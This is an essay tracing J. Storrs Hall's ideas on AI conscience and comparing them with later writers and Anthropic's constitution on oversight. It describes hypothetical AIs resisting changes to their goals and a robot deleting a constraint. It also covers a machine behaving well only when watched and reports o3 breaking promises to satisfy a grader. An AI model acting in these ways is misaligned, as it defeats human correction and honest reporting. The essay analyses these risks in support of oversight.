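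Hall described the human version of the problem in chapter 20. Psychologists at Newcastle University ran a coffee service in which people were supposed to put money in a box. The price list had a picture of flowers at the top in some weeks and a pair of eyes in others. In the weeks with the eyes, people paid nearly three times as much, so those weeks alone would have made them look more honest than they were. Hall thought this showed how crude human honesty is, and he expected AIs to be free of such blindness.

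## What Hall thought had to be right in advance, and how others answered from 2008 on

Hall hoped that machines would outgrow human blindness, but this didn't make him careless about how people should build the first ones. He accepted some parts of right motives beforehand and rejected others, and some of his answers changed between 2000 and 2007:

| Part of the claim | 2000 essay | 2006 lecture | Chapter 20 (2007) |
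|---|---|---|---|
| Starting motives matter | Yes: give machines a moral sense | Yes: give them traits that will last | Yes: do both |
| There is a deadline | Yes: teach them before they surpass us | Yes, for the lasting traits | Partly: people will probably have a decade |
| There is no later correction | No: moral codes keep evolving | Unclear: an AI can't test its values, but they will change | No: other AIs can reward and punish |
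| One system decides | No: there will be many societies of AIs | No: AIs will deal with one another | No: nobody will control the transition |

### What the makers have to put in

In 2000, Hall asked what an intelligent being owes to a less intelligent one. He said that machines would soon be more intelligent than people, and that before then people would need "to have taught them well their responsibilities toward us".

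In chapter 20, Hall described the fear that an AI improving itself might remove its conscience or build successors without one. He replied that the people who build the first AIs "stand at the watershed", because they choose whether the machines have a conscience at all. In the lecture, he had used "watershed" for a later moment, when AIs start helping to design AIs and self-interest gains an advantage. The two uses are compatible, since people would make the first choice and then lose some of their influence over later ones.

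His account of what the makers had to build in also changed. The 2000 essay was about an inborn moral sense, while the lecture was about lasting traits, such as the love of knowledge, that help a machine pursue almost any goal. Chapter 20 includes both, which makes it stronger than the lecture, because a machine with only the lasting traits could still have the goal of covering the Earth with paperclip factories.

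Hall also wrote that people, if they were wise enough, could build their "mind children" from the best aspects of themselves, and that "if this analysis is correct, that should be enough." This is the closest he came to saying that a good start would be sufficient.

### Brakes after the engine

Most AI researchers in 2007 paid no attention to moral structures. Hall found this unsurprising, because making a machine intelligent was hard enough and there was "time enough to worry about the brakes after the engine is working". He was explaining other people's priorities, but he seems to have at least half shared them. But in 2000 he had called it imperative to begin studying the moral sense in technical detail.

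Hall's own lecture reveals a flaw in the comparison with brakes. Unlike an engine being fitted with brakes, a learning AI can object to the change, because it judges any new utility function by its old one. If it develops without a conscience, it has no reason to accept one later. Hall's argument therefore implies a deadline for giving each machine a conscience, even if humanity as a whole has plenty of time.

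For example, a company might release a new AI every year for ten years, and the sixth might be the first that could prevent its makers from changing it. The company would have five chances to learn from its mistakes. A slower rise would give it more chances, but the company would still have to get the first such machine's motives right before switching it on, or rely on somebody to contain the machine afterwards.

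### Who could correct a machine later?

Hall expected people to own AIs at first. In chapter 20, he imagined offering a contract to an AI that did not exist yet: "If you'll work for me as a slave, I'll build you." Designers could make sure the AI would agree. Hall thought this might justify owning AIs in the short run, just as people own corporations without supposing the corporations resent it.

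He did not expect the arrangement to last, because people would compare it with human slavery and society would gain more from well-made AIs if they were free. Unlike babies, who have rights before they have responsibilities, robots would start with responsibilities and no rights, and would come to want both as their abilities grew.

An owner can retrain a machine or switch it off, but no one would have the right to do either to a free machine. So Hall expected people to deliberately give up much of their power to correct AIs. The law and the rest of society could still reward and punish the machines. Hall thought rewards and punishments would work on a machine that kept a coherent account of its past actions and used it to choose future ones. But punishment mostly corrects conduct. A burglar who fears prison may stop burgling without caring any more about his neighbours.

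People could also lose the ability to correct AIs without deciding to give it up. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) describe two routes to disaster. One involves a sudden jump in ability. In the other, AIs begin as obedient tools and take over more and more decisions because they do the work better and more cheaply. They become steadily harder to replace, even if they stop obeying.

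Suppose a hospital lets an AI set its patients' drug doses. In the first year, the pharmacists could quickly take the job back. Fifteen years later, most of them have retired, nobody has trained replacements, and switching off the AI would kill patients, even though the AI never outwitted anyone. A slow rise of AI gives people time to notice a fault, but they may lose the ability to fix it during that time.

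### Nobody in charge

Hall rejected the idea of a single winner more firmly than any other part of the claim. Much of the most advanced AI research had military or corporate sponsors, and he wrote that armies would hate a machine that questioned its orders on moral grounds, while companies would mainly want profit. So he expected many AIs with different goals, including some psychopaths, because somebody would build them however imprudent that was. He thought people could still nudge the whole population of AIs toward becoming "a stable community of moral agents".

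Having many AIs isn't safer in itself. If ten developers each have a 90 percent chance of giving their AI good motives, and their successes are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is only 35 percent. If one bad AI is enough to ruin everything, ten developers are much more dangerous than one. Hall's argument therefore depends on the good AIs being able to contain the bad ones. That is plausible if the bad ones behave like burglars, whom a mostly honest city can catch and lock up, but much less so if one of them can release a plague before anybody notices.

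Other writers wanted more control over who builds what. In 2005, Hibbard called for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines. Goertzel and Pitt thought that an outright ban on developing general AI would fail. In their view, lawmakers could not draw a clear line between ordinary AI and work leading to general intelligence, and a country that stopped would fall behind those that carried on. Cheating would also be hard to detect, because AI research leaves no physical traces like those of a nuclear test.

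These are good reasons to expect, as Hall did, that somebody will build the wrong kind of machine, but weaker reasons to give up on regulation. If good AIs have to keep bad ones in check, a law that only halves the number of bad ones is still worth having.

### A right start, but not right final values

Most of Hall's statements are consistent if he thought that AI had to start out right, but that its final values didn't have to be right in advance and success didn't depend on a single project. In 2000, he rejected special rules protecting humans and predicted that ultraintelligent beings would quickly discard moral theories "obviously rigged for our benefit". In 2006, he expected the motives of AIs to change beyond recognition. In 2007, he called building in the lasting traits "a strong first step", but warned that plenty of future AIs would be "simply selfish if not worse", whatever anyone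 did about the others.

Two of Hall's ideas don't fit so neatly. One is the search for invariants, traits that would survive every redesign, because it sets a requirement for the distant future as well as the start. But most of the traits on his list are abilities or habits, which leave open what the machine will ultimately want. The exception is trustworthiness, which he wanted AIs to keep permanently.

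The other is Hall's claim in 2000 that machines left to themselves would eventually evolve consciences. If that is true, machines could become moral without a right start, but people would still need one to avoid living through the rise and fall of many civilisations of superhuman sociopaths.

On this reading, Hall was closer to Yudkowsky than he might seem. Like Hall, Yudkowsky didn't ask for a finished moral code, only for an AI that wanted to learn friendliness and could recover from its makers' errors. They disagreed mainly about who would catch those errors. Yudkowsky relied on the AI itself, helped by its programmers, while Hall relied heavily on other AIs.

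### If the rise is fast, or one AI gets ahead

Hall's position depends on a slow rise and on rough equality among AIs, and the two could fail separately.

If a hundred AIs of similar ability all became superhuman in the same week, people would have no chance to practice first, but the AIs could still keep one another in check. For Hall's approach to work, enough of them would need to have consciences from the first day. Otherwise, they might still learn to cooperate with one another, but people would have little to offer them and no way to punish them.

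Losing equality among the AIs would do more damage, even if it took twenty years. Once one AI is far stronger than the rest, the outcome depends on its motives, and nobody else can correct them. All four parts of getting the motives right in advance then apply, and Hall's expectations about who would build the first AIs become alarming. If companies and armies run eight of the ten leading projects and leave out the conscience, while the other two include it, and each project is equally likely to get ahead, the chance that the winner has a conscience is one in five.

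In chapter 20, Hall admits that inequality could remove the pressure to cooperate, but he offers no separate plan for that case. The traits he wanted to build in would not be enough, because a machine with no equals has little to gain from being trustworthy. Hall would then need the leading AI to care about weaker beings for their own sake and to keep caring through every redesign, which is much the same as what Yudkowsky had asked for in 2001.

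### An AI that has to earn its living

Hall took part in a workshop on the social and ethical implications of general AI, held after AGI-08, the first conference on general AI. His argument that an AI would have to earn its living comes from his workshop paper, "Engineering Utopia". He also had a paper in the main AGI-08 proceedings on Variac, an "autogenous cognitive architecture", so he was working on how to build general AI as well as how to keep it safe.

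The economic argument affects the deadline as well as the speed of the takeoff. If an AI spends 95 percent of its time on paid work, its customers see a lot of what it does and can leave if they don't like it. In chapter 20, Hall had written that evolution would favour AIs whose behaviour leads to more AIs like them, even if only by being useful enough that people buy more.

Customers are a poor substitute for a conscience, however. They reward behavior that they want and can see, and a bank may be happy with a trading program that cheats other banks. They also have less influence over an AI that no longer needs their money. Paid work might keep a machine under observation for longer, but someone would still have to teach it right from wrong.

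### Bringing up an AI

At the same workshop, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj presented a paper on how an AI might develop ethically in stages. As Goertzel and Pitt describe it, the theory combines the work of two psychologists. Lawrence Kohlberg studied how people reason about justice, and Carol Gilligan studied moral judgment based on empathy and relationships. Goertzel and Bugaj held that a mind has to integrate both kinds of moral thinking before its ethics can mature.

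Neither an understanding of equal treatment nor empathy would be enough alone. A machine that understood only equal treatment might divide the last dose of a medicine between a sick child and a healthy adult, while a machine with only empathy might give it to whichever patient it happened to be talking to.

Hall had also compared the moral growth of an AI to that of a child, but in the lecture he did not explain who would raise it. In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt advised an AI's teachers to let it see them follow their own rules in many situations, and to reward or reproach its choices and explain why. They thought lectures on the nature of justice would be wasted on an AI that hadn't yet learned to share with its peers.

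Bugaj and Goertzel, in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, treated teaching an early AI good principles and behaving ethically toward it as parts of the same problem. They thought an AI should see its principles practiced in its own experience. This makes Hall's slave contract look unwise as well as questionable, because a machine taught about fairness by its owner may notice that the owner doesn't treat it fairly.

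An AI can also be taught good goals and later lose them. Goertzel (2008), in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, discussed "goal drift", in which an AI revises its code many times and the side effects gradually change its goals. He did not claim to have a solution. If each revision has a 99.9 percent chance of leaving the goals intact, the chance that they remain intact after 1,000 revisions is about 37 percent. Hall wanted an AI's motives to change as its understanding deepened, but drift changes them for no reason, and the two kinds of change might look alike from outside.

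Partly because of such problems, Goertzel and Pitt doubted that anyone could guarantee a friendly AI, and looked for ways to improve the odds. Two of their nine suggestions are close to Hall's ideas. One was to create a mutually supportive community of AIs, and the other was to keep the early stages of self-improvement slow, with a great deal of human involvement.

Hall predicted that AI would advance slowly, but Goertzel and Pitt treated slow progress as something to arrange. Their approach is safer because a forecast can be wrong, and a developer who trusts it has no reason to slow down when progress is faster than predicted.

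Goertzel and Pitt also disagreed with Hall about copying human morality. People often abuse great power when nobody can hold them to account, and a person who could outwit everyone else might abandon ethics altogether. They therefore preferred to give AIs a few explicit and fairly stable top goals, which humans don't really have. They proposed embedding each goal in a network of related concepts, so that an AI that lost the goal itself would still tend to act in line with it.

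### The genie with one instruction

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, took the stricter view in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They thought the only lasting solution might be to program an AI to want what people want before it improved itself beyond human control.

Hall had cited the low intelligence of most criminals as evidence that smarter machines would behave better. Muehlhauser and Helm, responding to him by name, argued that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human minds and societies that might explain the link between IQ and crime. They added that people like intelligence and so assume that intelligent beings have other good qualities too. To avoid this assumption, they used the term "superoptimizer" for a machine that is extremely good at achieving its goals, whatever they are.

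In their main argument, Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a genie that will come back in fifty years, take whatever moral theory you give it, and enforce that theory throughout the universe for ever. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it may fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one delightful moment. If you tell it to minimise human suffering, it may kill everyone painlessly. They concluded that no moral theory they knew of was safe to give it.

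This is a strong argument against giving an AI a finished moral theory, but Hall never proposed that. Their objection to learned ethics is a bigger problem for him. A machine that learns right and wrong from examples may pick up an accidental pattern in them. They repeat a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The network did well at first but failed on a later set of pictures. Somebody then noticed that all the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy day, so the network had only learned to detect shadows.

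The story may well be a legend, but a conscience could fail in the same way. If every thief in a machine's lessons ends up in prison, the machine might learn that getting caught is what makes theft wrong, and so behave well only while somebody is watching.

Muehlhauser and Helm also distinguished rules inside an AI's goals from rules added outside them. The utility function of the robot that delivers parcels might count only minutes, while a separate program blocks any route through the flowers. That program adds three minutes to every trip, so the robot deletes it as soon as it can. If the utility function itself subtracts ten points for crushed flowers, the robot has no reason to remove the penalty.

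In 2000, Hall left it unclear whether a conscience would be a separate program or part of the machine's goals. He described a moral sense as a power that overrides self-interest, which sounds like a separate program. But a conscience has to be part of the machine's goals to survive redesign. Muehlhauser and Helm warned that even this isn't enough, because a rule such as "do not harm humans" still depends on what counts as harm.

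Language models weaken one of their assumptions. The genie follows instructions so literally that the results are disastrous, whereas a modern chatbot usually understands what people mean by harm or theft well enough to discuss hard cases. But understanding a rule doesn't make a system follow it. OpenAI's o3, for example, broke its own promises in order to satisfy a grader.

Muehlhauser and Helm did not really answer Hall's argument about cooperation. They considered a single AI for simplicity and left the case Hall thought most likely, that of several AIs, to a footnote. There they wrote that several AIs might improve themselves at about the same time and compete for years or decades, with consequences that could be "even more unpredictable".

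Muehlhauser and Helm were closer to Hall on moral growth. They suggested that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, had thought longer and had resolved the contradictions in their wishes. Such an AI would presumably help a man who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't to quit, rather than give him more cigarettes. Yudkowsky had proposed a version of this in 2004. Muehlhauser and Helm liked the approach partly because it would allow moral progress to continue after someone had written the AI's goals.

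They admitted that nobody knew whose values to start from, how far different people's values would converge, or whether a machine would keep the resulting values as it improved itself. Even these advocates of setting goals first did not want to write the final values by hand.

### What should Archimedes have built?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, made the case for moral growth more vividly than Hall did. They imagined Archimedes building a long-lasting artificial mind with a fixed moral code, that of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. Later civilisations will probably find faults just as bad in our own code, including some we haven't noticed.

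They therefore asked how to build an AI that becomes more ethical than its makers, which Hall also wanted. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, could not have come up with its moves themselves, but they could define winning and have the machine find the moves. Nobody has an equally clear definition of ethical success.

Random change would not help, since most new moral ideas are bad. Building a "super" version of the makers' own ethics would not help either, because an ancient Greek who tried that might have produced a mind that still accepted slavery and had only refined its views on how to manage slaves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggested asking what strategy we would want Archimedes to follow if we couldn't tell him which of his beliefs were wrong.

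Some of the traits Hall proposed, though limited, pass this test. Archimedes could have given his machine a love of knowledge, a long planning horizon and an understanding of the benefits of cooperation without suspecting that slavery was wrong. Hall's advice to leave out feelings about rank does less well. Hall thought those feelings had made slavery stable for centuries, but an ancient Greek would probably have considered them a virtue and included them.

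The machine would then have to discover for itself that slavery is wrong. If it considered only economics, it might free the Greeks' slaves because they would produce more as free workers, but still reach the wrong conclusion about us because it wouldn't need our work.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had no finished answer either, but they explained more clearly than Hall why an AI's initial goals matter. Kurzweil had argued that intelligent beings will always be clever enough to escape control. Bostrom and Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to rewrite itself completely would not necessarily want to become hostile. They gave the example of Gandhi, who did not want to kill people and so would refuse a pill that made him want to, because he could foresee that he would then probably kill some.

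The same stability that would keep Gandhi peaceful would also keep Archimedes's machine in favour of slavery. Builders therefore want a mind that can tell corruption from moral discovery, so that it resists the first and accepts the second. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought people would first have to understand the structure of ethical questions about as well as they understand chess. They also suspected, though they admitted this was controversial, that designs based on probability theory would keep their goals more predictably than designs produced by artificial evolution. That counts against relying on the evolutionary pressures that Hall expected to shape AIs.

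They also had a sensible reply to anyone who asks whether AIs will be good or evil, which was to ask which design the person meant. Hall often wrote about "AIs" as though they were one species with a common character. He said in the same chapter that they would differ, but his prediction that they stood "a very good chance" of being morally better than people depends heavily on which ones people build.

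### How developers divide the question now

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have, combines moral growth with human oversight. Anthropic hopes to avoid the Archimedes problem, in which Claude's ethics would stay limited by its makers' mistakes or the outlook of their time. But for now it wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, even when Claude judges that undermining them would be right.

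The constitution also distinguishes between obeying orders and accepting oversight, which Hall's discussion of Milgram treated as one. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong and may say why, but it should not lie to the people overseeing it, sabotage their work or try to escape. Such a machine could refuse to give the electric shocks in Milgram's experiment and still let its makers switch it off.

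An example with invented numbers shows why a developer might want human oversight even if it thinks its AI is probably good. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that training has produced bad values, an uncorrected bad AI does 100 points of harm, and human interference with a good one does 1 point. Without oversight, the expected harm is 10 points. If oversight catches a bad AI 80 percent of the time, the expected harm falls to 2.9 points, with 0.9 from interfering with good AIs and 2 from bad ones it misses.

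The advantage disappears once the chance of bad values falls below about 1.2 percent. A developer with good enough evidence could therefore relax its control, much as Hall expected owners to free their AIs. Anthropic likewise says its priority on oversight suits the current period, when people can't yet verify an AI's values well enough to trust its judgment over their own.

Anthropic treats starting motives as very important, but it tries to keep later correction possible in case it has got them wrong. Willingness to accept correction is itself a motive, so this helps only if training instils it. Yudkowsky's 2001 distinction therefore still applies, since the makers can recover from errors in many of the AI's values, but not from an error in the one that lets them repair the rest.

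It is hard to establish how well this works. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had foreseen part of the difficulty when they wrote that engineers have to verify what a general AI is trying to do, because they can't check its behaviour in every situation it might meet.

In the meantime, AI's limited ability offers some protection, because people can correct a machine that can't stop them, whatever its motives. This gives developers some of the practice that Hall expected from a slow rise in AI's abilities. But the same developers are working to make AI more capable, which weakens this protection and leaves them relying more on each new model's motives.
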